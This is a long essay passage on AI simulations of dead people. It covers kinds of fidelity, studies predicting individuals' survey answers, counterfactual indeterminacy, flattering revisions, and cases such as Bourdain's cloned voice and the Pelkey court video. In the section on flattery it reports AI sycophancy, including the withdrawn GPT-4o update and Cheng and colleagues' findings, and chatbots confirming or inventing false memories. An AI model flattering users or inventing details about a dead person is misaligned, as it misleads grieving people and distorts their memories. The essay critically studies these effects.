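A simulation can be faithful to the facts of a person's life, their manner of speech, their values and judgments, or their relationship with a particular listener. Edith, an invented example, borrowed against her house in 1981 to open a dress shop with her husband. They lost the shop and the house two years later, and for the rest of her life she told people never to borrow for a business. But when her granddaughter Rosa wanted advice, Edith instead asked her questions until Rosa had made up her own mind.

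After Edith's death, Rosa asks a persona model whether to take out a loan and open a bakery. It answers: "Do it, petal. Grandad and I borrowed for the shop in 1974 and never looked back. So there."

The simulation gets Edith's manner right, since she called everyone "petal" and often finished with "so there". Its facts are wrong, because the date is off by seven years and the shop failed. Its advice contradicts what she believed for nearly forty years. It also gets her relationship with Rosa wrong, since Edith would not have told Rosa what to do.

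Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. The model could get the date right and still recommend the loan. A short third-person note saying that Edith lost her house and distrusted business loans would be faithful to her life and opinions without sounding like her. "Never borrow, petal, we lost the house over it" would also sound like her, but she would have said it to a neighbour, not to Rosa.

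Rosa will first notice mistakes in how the simulation talks, because she knows how her grandmother talked. The Boulder participants also minded a wrong word more than an invented fact. But Rosa may never have heard about the debt, and she can't easily check what Edith would have thought of the bakery. So she is best able to judge whether the simulation sounds like Edith, which helps her least in deciding whether to take the loan.

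Different techniques produce different kinds of fidelity. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated a volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Further training on the messages helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, while retrieving old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. *TwinVoice* (2025), a set of tests for simulations of individuals, scores opinions, memory, tone and sentence structure separately. The models tested were weakest on memory and sentence structure.

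### Which version of the person

The reply that misrepresents Edith at seventy might have been accurate for her at thirty, when she had just signed the loan. Someone has to decide which period of her life a simulation should match before anyone can judge its accuracy.

Medical ethicists face the same choice with dementia. *To Know or Not to Know*, an article on early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, discusses whether doctors should follow a decision patients made early, when clearly competent, or their last one before losing the ability to decide. The later view usually reflects more experience. Edith at seventy, for example, knew how the shop had turned out. But people near death may be frightened or confused, and a widower may miss his wife as she was at thirty.

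Families often leave this choice to chance by using whatever material survives. People who die now tend to leave far more messages from their last ten or fifteen years than from their youth. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages made their simulation more like the volunteer up to about eight years back, after which the resemblance levelled off and slightly declined. They measured resemblance mainly by comparing the simulation's wording with the volunteer's recent answers. So the result suggests old messages are a poor guide to who someone is now, but families can't use it to decide whether the most recent version is the one to simulate.

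People also behave differently in different company. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Wellyanto built from 434,085 messages exchanged with 2,949 people on six services, including two dating apps. A model that draws on such an archive without sorting it may answer a grandchild in the tone of a work email. Morris and Brubaker suggest that one person could have several simulations, each for a different audience. That would help each simulation reflect how the person behaved with its audience, but someone would have to sort the messages, and a wife might be upset if the version for colleagues joked more than hers.

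A simulation can also either stay as the person was at death or take in later events. Telling the model that Rosa has married is a much smaller change than letting its opinions develop. Suppose Edith voted for the same party all her life, and after her death the party reversed the policy she cared about most. A model fixed at her death will keep praising the party for a policy it has dropped. An updated model has to guess whether she was loyal to the party or to the policy, though she may never have had to choose between them.

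*Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes a related distinction for children between what their adult selves would decide now and what they would later be glad someone had decided. Similarly, Edith's first reaction to the party's change might have differed from her view after living with it for five years.

If Edith left no instructions, there may be no correct version of her to simulate, but whoever builds the model can at least say which one they chose, such as "Edith in her sixties, as her family knew her". An unlabelled mixture is worse than any single version, because a model with Edith's confidence at thirty and her memories at seventy simulates a woman who never existed.

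### How well models predict living people

Researchers can check simulations of living people against the people themselves, which they can't do with Edith. In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, races, regions and politics. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later.

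The simulation itself was simple. The researchers gave a language model one person's interview, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the survey questions. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The original work dates from 2024, but the current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

| How the answers were predicted | Share matching the person's own answer |
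|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because someone who knew nothing about the individual could get 59.3% right. A two-hour interview added about ten percentage points, and other survey answers added about three more. Those gains reflect real knowledge of the individual, and they bring accuracy close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. But most of the correct answers would also have been correct for an average American.

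Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much less encouraging results. They simulated people using each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations' answers with the same people's answers in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. They scored each simulated answer by how close it was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation chose 6, it was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833.

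The full simulations had an average accuracy of 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more with ranking people, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was still only about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. The full simulations' answers were also closer to those of the uninformed model than to those of the people they simulated.

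Park and colleagues tested for that last problem and found the reverse. Simulations given an interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with an uninformed model 64% of the time. The two teams used different models and material. Peng and colleagues also asked about many new situations, whereas Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which covers familiar topics such as religion and trust in institutions. A mourner's questions are probably more like those about new situations.

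A simulation can score well on average without capturing anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this with personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors because they stayed close to what most people answer. A simulation of Edith could likewise score well by giving the opinions of a typical retired shopkeeper. It would do worst on whatever made her unusual, which is often what her family misses.

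Even a fairly high score allows many mistakes over a long conversation. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a person's yes-or-no views, and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it gets ten in a row right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. On average it gets eight right and two wrong, and Rosa has no way to tell which two.

Real errors are correlated, because a model that misunderstands someone's religion will get several related questions wrong. This makes perfect runs more common. If the model is right 95% of the time about half of people and 65% of the time about the other half, its average is still 80%, but the chance of ten correct answers for a randomly chosen person rises to about 31%. Nearly all those runs are about people the model understands well, and Rosa can't tell from the overall average whether her grandmother is one of them.

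Getting ten in a row is also hard for living people. Someone who repeats 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks has only a 10% chance of repeating all ten, by the same calculation. However, when a living person changes an answer, the new one is still theirs.

### From surveys to conversation

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the interview study the strongest evidence so far on how well a model can match a particular person, but notes that the study deliberately covers only a narrow part of the question. Nobody who knew the participants talked to the simulations.

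Park and colleagues' own results show how much a survey leaves out. When they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of talking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. So a model can do well on the survey with almost no information about how the person talked. They also had participants play games in which they divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger. The interview-based simulations predicted these choices no better than guessing the group average for everyone. What people say in an interview may be a poor guide to how generous they are, and a grieving daughter often asks how her father would have treated someone.

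Peng and colleagues found that simulated and real answers matched less well on topics where people want to look good. Families often discuss such topics, including money, favouritism and old quarrels.

Friends are also harder to convince than strangers. Guo and colleagues showed people the volunteer's real answer alongside several simulated ones and asked them to rank how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, often ranked a simulated answer above the real one. Seven friends of at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any simulated one. A provider that demonstrates its product to people who never met the dead person has therefore not shown that it will convince the family.

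In a live test in *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people mistook the best simulations for the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best system that relied on instructions alone. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 of Wellyanto's friends chat with both him and a simulation of him for up to ten minutes. Thirteen correctly picked the real Wellyanto, too few to rule out guessing. The simulation used an older Google model, so a newer one might do better.

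Passing this test is weak evidence of fidelity. In an earlier round of the same research, which used no AI, friends tried to tell a real friend from another friend imitating them, and succeeded in only 17 of 30 games. The players had ten minutes to discuss an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories, so the conversations revealed little about anyone.

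The friends' comments are more informative than the score because they show that the simulation copied Wellyanto's writing style better than his reactions. Several friends thought it overdid the style, with too many emojis and repeated phrases. One became suspicious because it ignored an insult when the real man "would've pushed back". The researchers had told the model to stay on topic, which may have made it less argumentative.

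Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested manner and judgment separately. They simulated 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers, and had the simulations hold a first conversation in place of pairs who had really met. The simulated conversations gave some useful information about how much the real pairs had liked each other, but the simulations correctly predicted which of the two had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, barely better than chance. Further training on people's own speech did not improve the predictions, and in a later, exploratory round it made them worse, partly because the trained simulations kept repeating whole sentences. The experiment shows that engineers can't assume a better imitation of someone's voice will improve judgment, though the repetition means it doesn't show that better imitation must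 harm judgment.

### Questions the dead person never faced

All these tests compare a prediction with a real answer, but some questions about Edith may have no real answer, even in principle.

A question can have an answer even if Edith never heard it. If a stranger had phoned Rosa and asked for her savings, Edith would have told her to hang up, whatever day it was. But suppose Rosa's husband is offered a job abroad that would separate the couple for two years. Edith admired ambition and thought families should stay together, and she never had to choose between the two. She would have had to think about it, and her conclusion might have depended on who asked, how they put it and what else had happened that week. If so, no fact about Edith as she was determines what she would have said.

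Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, raise this problem for substituted judgment in medicine. They argue that asking what an incapacitated patient would have chosen gives little guidance until someone specifies how competent the imagined patient is and what their outlook and circumstances are. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* discusses Barnbaum's proposal to imagine the situation most like the actual one except that the patient can express a wish. This rules out adding convenient facts until the patient agrees. But it doesn't settle Edith's case, because many imagined situations are equally close to the actual one. For example, Rosa might ask her on a Monday, or Rosa's husband might ask her on a Friday. If Edith approves in some of these situations and objects in others, the proposal doesn't determine which answer to follow.

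Philosophers of language have a standard example of this kind. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? Neither answer seems better. According to Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, Robert Stalnaker treated such pairs of statements as vague. On that view, "Edith would have approved" may be neither true nor false. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, defends the principle that every such statement is either true or false. He points out that denying that Edith would have approved is different from saying that she would have disapproved. "She would have approved" and "she would have disapproved" can then both be false, because she might have done either. Shaffer thinks the puzzle is only about what we can know.

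Rosa doesn't have to settle this dispute, because none of the three views justifies a confident claim from the model that Edith would have approved. That claim is not true on Stalnaker's view, false on Williamson's, and impossible for anyone to know on Shaffer's.

People who knew Edith well could often tell from her character what she would have thought, as with the stranger on the phone. But in Park and colleagues' survey, living people changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks. Some of those changes were probably careless mistakes or real changes of mind. Others suggest that the person had no settled view and formed one when asked, which is even more likely with a question they have never considered.

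Another reply is that courts decide what would have happened all the time, such as what an injured person would have earned without the accident. *Loss Counterfactuals* argues that indeterminacy is no real obstacle to such reasoning in law. That may be right, but a court has to decide who pays, so it needs a finding even when the evidence is thin, and it has rules about who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. Rosa and her husband can decide without a finding about Edith.

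### Refusing, giving a range or answering anyway

When there may be no fact about what Edith would have said, the model could decline to answer, describe several things she might have said, or give one plausible reply.

Beatrice Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, which is about software that predicts patients' wishes, gives the best argument for declining. If a patient's records contain their view on the matter, the family can read it directly, with its date and context. If they don't, the software substitutes what people in general tend to say, in a style that makes the answer look personal. Marchegiani would instead have software find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Rosa might then get a 1984 letter in which Edith told her sister about losing the house, and no statements about jobs abroad.

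This would prevent invented opinions, and it suits decisions with serious consequences. But evidence can help answer a question without containing the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Rosa could draw many of those inferences herself from the quotations, unless there were thousands of them. Refusing to say what Edith would have thought of the stranger on the phone would also be too cautious.

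The model can keep such inferences and show their limits by giving a range of possibilities. It could say that Edith might have worried about the separation or been proud of the offer, and then quote what she wrote about each. Earp and colleagues similarly describe statistical predictions of patients' wishes as holding only within a certain level of confidence. Researchers can test such estimates on living people, as Park and colleagues did when they asked for the probability of each possible answer for 200 participants.

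A range should also come with the reason for the uncertainty. "A 60% chance that she would have approved" could mean that Edith had a firm view which the family hasn't found, or that she was torn. A forgotten letter could resolve the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Ranges work best in the third person, since a cloned voice saying "I might have approved or I might not" would sound odd. Even when given a range, Rosa could remember only the part she likes.

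Others are content with a plausible answer, which is enough for some purposes. A writer in Scientific American complained to a simulation of a combative father about how he had treated his family, and it replied, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The writer thought this sounded like the father and began to see him less bitterly. The therapist Robert Neimeyer sometimes gets a similar effect without software by asking patients to imagine a dead relative healed of the pain that relative carried in life. The patient knows the reply is imagined, and it can be useful even if it isn't what the relative would have said.

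A plausible answer isn't enough when someone relies on it as evidence of what the dead person thought. If Rosa's husband turns down the job because "Edith" disapproved, or Rosa quotes the model to settle an argument with her mother, it matters that the opposite answer was just as plausible. The same is true when someone presents the model's invented words in public. For these uses, the model should quote Edith's own words or decline to answer. For ordinary advice, giving a range of plausible answers is usually better than quoting or declining.

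Rosa can run a simple check herself by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the simulated grandmother approves of the job in some and objects in others, the model has no firm basis for either answer. If the answer is always approval, Rosa has learned only that the model is consistent, and it might be just as consistent when simulating a grandmother it had invented.

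## Flattering revisions of the dead

A flattering revision makes a simulated person kinder, more agreeable or more admirable than the real one was. A family has little reason to complain about a simulated grandmother who approves of everything, even though she may differ from the real woman in many ways. Random mistakes about Edith would make the simulation stricter on some days and softer on others, and Rosa might notice. Flattering mistakes consistently favour what most mourners would like to believe.

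### Where the flattery comes from

Flattering revision often begins with what the user supplies. One of Li and Lan's interviewees gave her chatbot a timeline of how she and her late boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A timeline of their arguments might have been just as informative about him, but few mourners would write one. The granddaughter in the scarf conversation did tell the model about her grandmother's illnesses and the regrets of her youth. Her grandmother would probably have thanked her for leaving out the family's secrets. The same omission can protect a dead woman's privacy and make her simulation more admirable, so forbidding omissions would be a bad way to prevent flattery.

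Corrections can add more flattery even if the model has no bias. Suppose it invents 50 kind details about a father and 50 unkind ones. His daughter objects to 40 of the unkind ones, because they upset her, and to only 10 of the kind ones. The simulated father then keeps 40 invented kindnesses and 10 invented faults. The daughter who corrected her simulated father's way of talking also admitted that she was letting her memories of his sternness fade, so the memory she relied on to correct the model was growing softer too.

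In King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, people who tried several services that simulate the dead describe giving a bot more information about themselves and getting their exact phrases back in stiff replies. When death came up, one bot called it "all a bit foggy now" and proposed a cheerier topic. Families often miss a dead person's faults too. In an example from Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, a woman found that her simulated mother had the right voice and face but lacked her "quirks and foibles and inner life".

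Heirs and executors care about the dead person's reputation, and they may control the archive. Jane Austen's sister Cassandra, who was both her heir and her executor, burned most of her letters and cut passages out of others. About 160 survive. In 1870 their nephew James Edward Austen-Leigh published a memoir that portrayed Jane as sweet-tempered. Even if the software were neutral, a persona model of Austen trained on the surviving letters would reflect Cassandra's choices.

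The last source is sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it praise users so freely that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

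Myra Cheng and colleagues measured AI sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may agree less readily, but a provider that wants customers to return still has a reason to keep its models agreeable. *Tool or Companion?* warns that such validation can reinforce distorted perceptions of reality.

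A sycophantic model flatters the user, and it flatters the dead only if the user wants to think well of them. A woman who is furious with her late husband could describe him as a monster and get a simulation that admits everything. Instructions to play a difficult person may also fail to overcome a model's training to be pleasant, so a simulation of a man who enjoyed arguing may give in as soon as the user pushes back.

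### The interviews at Fudan University

Li and Lan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, describe how their 26 interviewees' memories changed in a sequence that starts with reinforcement. The model builds its replies from what the user entered and keeps bringing those things up, so the user recalls them repeatedly. A 19-year-old woman said her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that chatting with the simulated grandmother had "deepened the precious memories between us".

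Recalling only pleasant things about a dead person can change the overall picture of them, even if every memory is accurate. Psychologists have found that practising some items from a set can make related, unpractised ones harder to recall. A granddaughter who talks every week about her grandmother's cooking but never about her temper may gradually find the temper harder to remember.

Li and Lan next discuss idealisation. The stern father's 40-year-old daughter said she would "gradually forget" his stubborn and severe sides "because I don't want my father to become like that". Her father was dead, so she seems to have been thinking of the simulation. She was deciding what it should be like and what to remember about him at the same time.

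In the final stage, new material blurs into old. People tell the model about their present lives, and it has to reply with things the dead person never said. A 20-year-old man who showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of his village felt that their relationship was continuing, as if his grandfather were still alive. Li and Lan use the scarf story as an example of blurring, but the granddaughter reported only doubt and didn't say that she remembered the scarf.

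The interviews are good evidence that such things happen to some people, but weaker evidence that they happen in sequence. Li and Lan did not follow anyone from one stage to the next. The woman who illustrates the first stage had used her model for twelve months, the one who illustrates idealisation for three, and the one with the scarf for six. Li and Lan also asked people directly whether the conversations had "subtly influenced" their memories, which may have suggested the idea to some of them.

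The sample is also unusual. Twenty of the 26 were women, nobody was older than 40, and half had simulated a grandparent. Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people open to the technology. The one-month minimum also excluded anyone who tried a simulation once and hated it.

The researchers also had no independent record of what the dead people had been like, and no comparison group of mourners who used no software. People idealise the dead even without software. Pillay, in *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, quotes someone whose grandfather "used to yell at my grandmother all the time" but was remembered as the most wonderful man in the world after he died. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist admits desperately wanting to trust memories of a dead loved one, but calls that a bad argument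 for trusting them. The daughter's memory of her father's sternness might have faded anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

### Ward on mnemonic distortion

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward accepts that memory is unreliable without AI, but thinks simulations of the dead add a distinctive risk. Ward's paper "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 November 2026. Mnemonic distortion is Ward's term for invented output about a dead person becoming part of how the user remembers them. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

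1. A generative simulation keeps producing new claims about the dead person, whatever the user wants from it.
2. Some of these claims are accurate and others are invented, but they come in the same voice and style, from the same apparent speaker.
3. So users can't easily tell them apart, and the accurate claims make the invented ones more believable.
4. What users come to believe about the dead person gets into their memory of that person.
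5. So part of what they remember comes from the software, and it may crowd out what they remembered before.

A son who asks his simulated father about today's news will come away with some idea of what his father would have thought, even if he says he only wants to feel close to him and doesn't treat the simulation as a source of information. A photograph doesn't have this effect, because it contains no new claims, but that difference is getting smaller. Pillay reports that in June 2025 Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, used software from the image company Midjourney to animate a real photograph of his late mother hugging him as a child, and the software made up the movement.

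Ward calls the problem in the second and third steps boundary conflation, and explains it by comparing a simulation to a biography. Suppose you read a biography of an author you know well. Much of it matches what you already know, so you believe the rest. If the biographer invented some of the rest and didn't mark which parts, your picture of the author is partly false. Ward adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, that they trust a source more when it responds to them, and that grief can impair their judgment.

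A daughter usually knows her mother much better than a reader knows an author, which should help her catch mistakes. One participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected to find a simulation "ridiculous" if it differed greatly from the person remembered, and that is probably right. But a forgotten kindness on a windy day is a small difference, and it fits what the granddaughter already believed about her grandmother. Knowing someone's character therefore helps a user notice when a simulation gets that character wrong, but hardly protects them against plausible stories that fit it.

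The fourth step needs the most support, since believing a story isn't the same as remembering it. The granddaughter knows she heard about the scarf from a chatbot, but people often remember information after forgetting where they got it. In five years she may picture the scarf clearly without recalling that conversation.

Even a sweet false memory is a harm in Ward's sense, because it damages what the user knows, whether or not it hurts. An invented memory can also weaken someone's trust in genuine ones, as when the scarf story made the granddaughter wonder whether she was forgetting real events. And if she wants to remember her grandmother, and not just someone pleasant, a false memory gives her less of what she wants even if she never finds out it is false.

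Ward holds that this isn't inevitable and depends on design. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, a paper from the same journal, places playback services such as HereAfter at one end of the range of products. Such a service can't invent details like a scarf, but the result can still be flattering, since a father who records his own life story will probably leave out the shouting. Testers for King's College London also found archive-based tools calmer but more rigid.

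Less drastic changes would help too. A provider could mark every sentence that rests on the dead person's messages and link it to the source. It could also forbid the model to describe any shared event that the user hasn't mentioned and the archive doesn't contain. The simulated grandmother could then have asked about the photograph instead of explaining it. Some users would find her less lifelike, and a company that competes on realism may not want to make the change.

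### Experiments on false memories

Experiments support the claim that conversation with AI can alter what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned some of them as witnesses. Five of the questions were misleading. Some answered a survey, some a chatbot with a fixed script, and some a chatbot running on a language model. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The number of false memories from this chatbot had not fallen a week later.

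The researchers had set up the generative chatbot to agree with people's answers, which probably explains much of its effect. If a witness accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it. A sycophantic persona model could do the same to a user who half remembers an event, and its confirmation would carry more authority if it were simulating a grandmother who was supposedly there.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes another study by Pat Pataranutaporn and others, in which 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In some conditions, the summary or chatbot included false details. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations increased them further. So being able to talk to a misleading source may itself make false memories more likely,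 which fits Ward's point about responsive sources.

In both studies the researchers misled people on purpose, but Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno (2026) started with ordinary mistakes. They asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of two short animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). People who read a summary with a wrong detail tended to remember the clip as the summary described it. Evidently, software can leave out the most important and unpleasant event even when nobody asks it to.

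These findings concern events that participants had just seen or read about and that meant little to them. An older experiment comes closer to mourning. In 1995 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the crime video study, and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three true ones, and the researchers had made up the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the invented event fully or partly, as did about a third in a larger replication in 2023. The false story was mixed in with true ones from the family, much as the invented passages are in Ward's biography.

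Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with persona models of the dead. Existing experiments make it likely that a simulation can implant a memory of an afternoon that never happened. They are weaker evidence that it can make someone remember a cruel father as gentle, because a person's view of a parent rests on thousands of events. Changing that view would probably take a long time and some cooperation from the user, like that of the daughter who wanted to forget.

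### A harsh father apologises

In an invented example, Viktor shouted at his son Pavel throughout Pavel's childhood, mocked his stammer and sometimes hit him. Viktor never apologised to anyone. After Viktor's death, Pavel describes all this to a general-purpose chatbot and tells it to answer as his father. It replies: "I was wrong to treat you like that. You were a child and you deserved better. I'm sorry."

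Pavel cries, and sleeps well for the first time in weeks. His relief is real, even if Viktor would never have used those words. Pavel also has no other way of hearing them, because his father is dead and can no longer change his mind.

The relief depends partly on what Pavel takes the apology to be. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm argue in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* that a relationship with a chatbot of a dead person can't truly continue the relationship with that person. If they are right, Viktor has not apologised, and nobody else can do it for him. If Pavel concludes that his father was sorry after all, he has been misled about the most important fact in their relationship. But the sentence that helps him most may be "you deserved better", which is true and doesn't need to come from Viktor. His sister Irena, who was there, could tell him the same thing.

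Viktor's own claim to be portrayed accurately is less obvious. The apology makes him look better by Pavel's standards because it gives him a remorse he never showed, but a proud man who thought he had raised his children properly would have been furious at having to grovel. Having hit his son, Viktor may well have lost any claim to kindness, though not necessarily to truthful treatment. But the truth is hardly in his favour here, and his reputation barely changes as long as only Pavel hears the apology. His claim is therefore fairly weak, and the better reasons for accuracy concern the living.

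Irena is older than Pavel and remembers Viktor behaving worse. She thinks the apology gives him credit for something he refused to do for forty years. Their brother Tomas, born ten years after Pavel, remembers a father who had stopped drinking and drove him to football matches, and he thinks the simulation confesses to too much. Both may be remembering accurately, because Viktor changed. The model has only Pavel's account, and it would have apologised just as readily if Pavel had exaggerated.

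Neither sibling can reasonably demand that Pavel give up a private conversation, but they can object if he plays it to them as news about their father or uses it to settle what happened in their childhood. Pavel also has something to lose if he stops comparing memories with Irena and Tomas. Their disagreement will be unpleasant, but it is the best check he has on what his father was like. If the model tells him that they never understood him, the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest he may become less willing to make peace with them.

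On balance, Pavel should be able to hear an apology if he asks for one, but the model shouldn't volunteer it or present it as Viktor's change of heart. It could first say that Viktor never apologised, as far as anyone knows, and then offer what an apology might have sounded like. Saying so first might spoil the effect, but one of Li and Lan's interviews suggests it might not. In that interview, a persona model of a woman's grandmother wrote that it could only hug her "in emptiness" and was sorry. The woman was deeply moved by the admission and apologised back. If Viktor did express regret somewhere, in a letter or to a friend, the model should quote that, because it would mean more to Pavel than anything the model could write.

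### Eulogies, kind biographies and the empty chair

People have always softened their accounts of the dead, and this sometimes seems harmless or even good. At Viktor's funeral, Tomas might have talked about the football matches and left out the rest. Kathleen Higgins, in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Remembering the dead*, holds that we honour the dead by using memories to keep up a relationship with them, while staying open to new insights those memories provoke. This doesn't require a fully accurate image or a perfectly whitewashed one. On this view, choosing the kinder memories can be a good way to remember someone.

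A eulogy is also easy to discount, because everyone present knows who is speaking and that people say nice things at funerals, and many of them remember what the speaker left out. Tomas speaks for ten minutes about his father, using things that happened. The simulated Viktor speaks as the father, adds things that didn't happen, and can go on for years with nobody else in the room. Leaving things out doesn't change Pavel's own memories, at least at first, but invented events give him a rival account of the past.

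Human biographers have invented things too. In 1806, Mason Locke Weems added the story of the young George Washington and the cherry tree to his biography, and Americans repeated it for generations. Weems did more to distort the public memory of a dead man than most chatbots could. But he published under his own name in dated editions, so historians could find where the story first appeared and see that it had no known earlier source. Pavel could do something similar only if the service kept a full transcript, which a provider could easily offer, and he thought to check it.

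The empty-chair exercise is closest to what Pavel did, since it also involves words the dead person never said. A therapist asks the patient to imagine someone sitting in an empty chair and talk to them, and the patient may then change seats and answer as that person. In a trial published in 1995, Sandra Paivio and Leslie Greenberg randomly assigned 34 people with unresolved feelings about someone important to them to therapy built around this exercise or to a group that taught them about such feelings. Those who had the therapy improved more, and most kept their gains a year later. No simulation of a dead person has comparable supporting evidence.

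If Pavel sat in his father's chair and apologised, he would know that he had made up the apology himself. He might also find that he couldn't do it, because the Viktor he remembers would have crossed his arms and said nothing. That would be painful, but it would tell him something about what he believes, and a therapist would be there to help him with it. With the chatbot, he avoids this difficulty because it produces a fluent apology in seconds. It can also add a detail he would never have thought of, such as his father standing outside his bedroom door one night, ashamed to come in. Because the detail didn't come from Pavel, as it would have in the chair, it feels like news about his father, and he has no way to check it.

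## Statements the dead person never made

Only Pavel heard his simulated father's apology. But when a simulation addresses a court or the public, people who never knew the dead person may act on what they hear, so it matters where the words came from. The same voice may deliver words the dead person wrote but never said aloud, a script someone else wrote, or a language model's answer to a question. The dead person had less to do with each successive kind of statement.

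### Anthony Bourdain's email

The American chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain died in 2018. Three years later Morgan Neville released *Roadrunner*, a documentary about him. Neville told The New Yorker that he wanted three quotations in Bourdain's voice but had no recordings of them, so he gave a software company about a dozen hours of other recordings to build a model of the voice. One quotation came from an email to the artist David Choe, in which Bourdain called his life "sort of shit now" and asked whether Choe was happy. Choe begins reading the email aloud on screen, and then the film switches to the cloned voice. Neville didn't tell viewers about the cloning in the film, and he said they would not be able to pick out the other cloned lines.

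Bourdain really did write that question to his friend in an email. Documentary makers often hire actors to read dead people's letters, and few viewers mind. But an email has no tone of voice. Bourdain might have meant the question tenderly or bitterly, and the clone's audio had to use one particular delivery. Viewers could also reasonably conclude that he had spoken the words into a microphone, when he had only typed them. A caption would have corrected this fairly small falsehood.

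A caption would not have shown that Bourdain would have agreed. Neville said in an interview that Bourdain's widow and literary executor had told him Bourdain would have been "cool with that". The widow, Ottavia Busia, who was separated from Bourdain when he died, publicly denied saying so.

### Christopher Pelkey in court

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025. Before an American judge sentences a defendant, the victim's relatives can usually give a victim impact statement, which describes the person they lost and how the crime has affected them.

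Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 such statements from people who had known him but struggled to write her own. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, she did not forgive Horcasitas and did not want to tell him she did, but she could easily imagine her brother forgiving him, so she wrote a script for her brother. Her husband and a business partner had a few days to turn it into a video, using Pelkey's funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage. They removed the sunglasses from his hat and trimmed his beard, which had been confusing the software.

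The simulated Pelkey first said that he was a version of Chris Pelkey "recreated through AI". He thanked the people who had come, then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," he said. Wales had left out of the script anything she was unsure her brother would say. The simulated Pelkey never told Horcasitas "I forgive you" or asked for a particular punishment.

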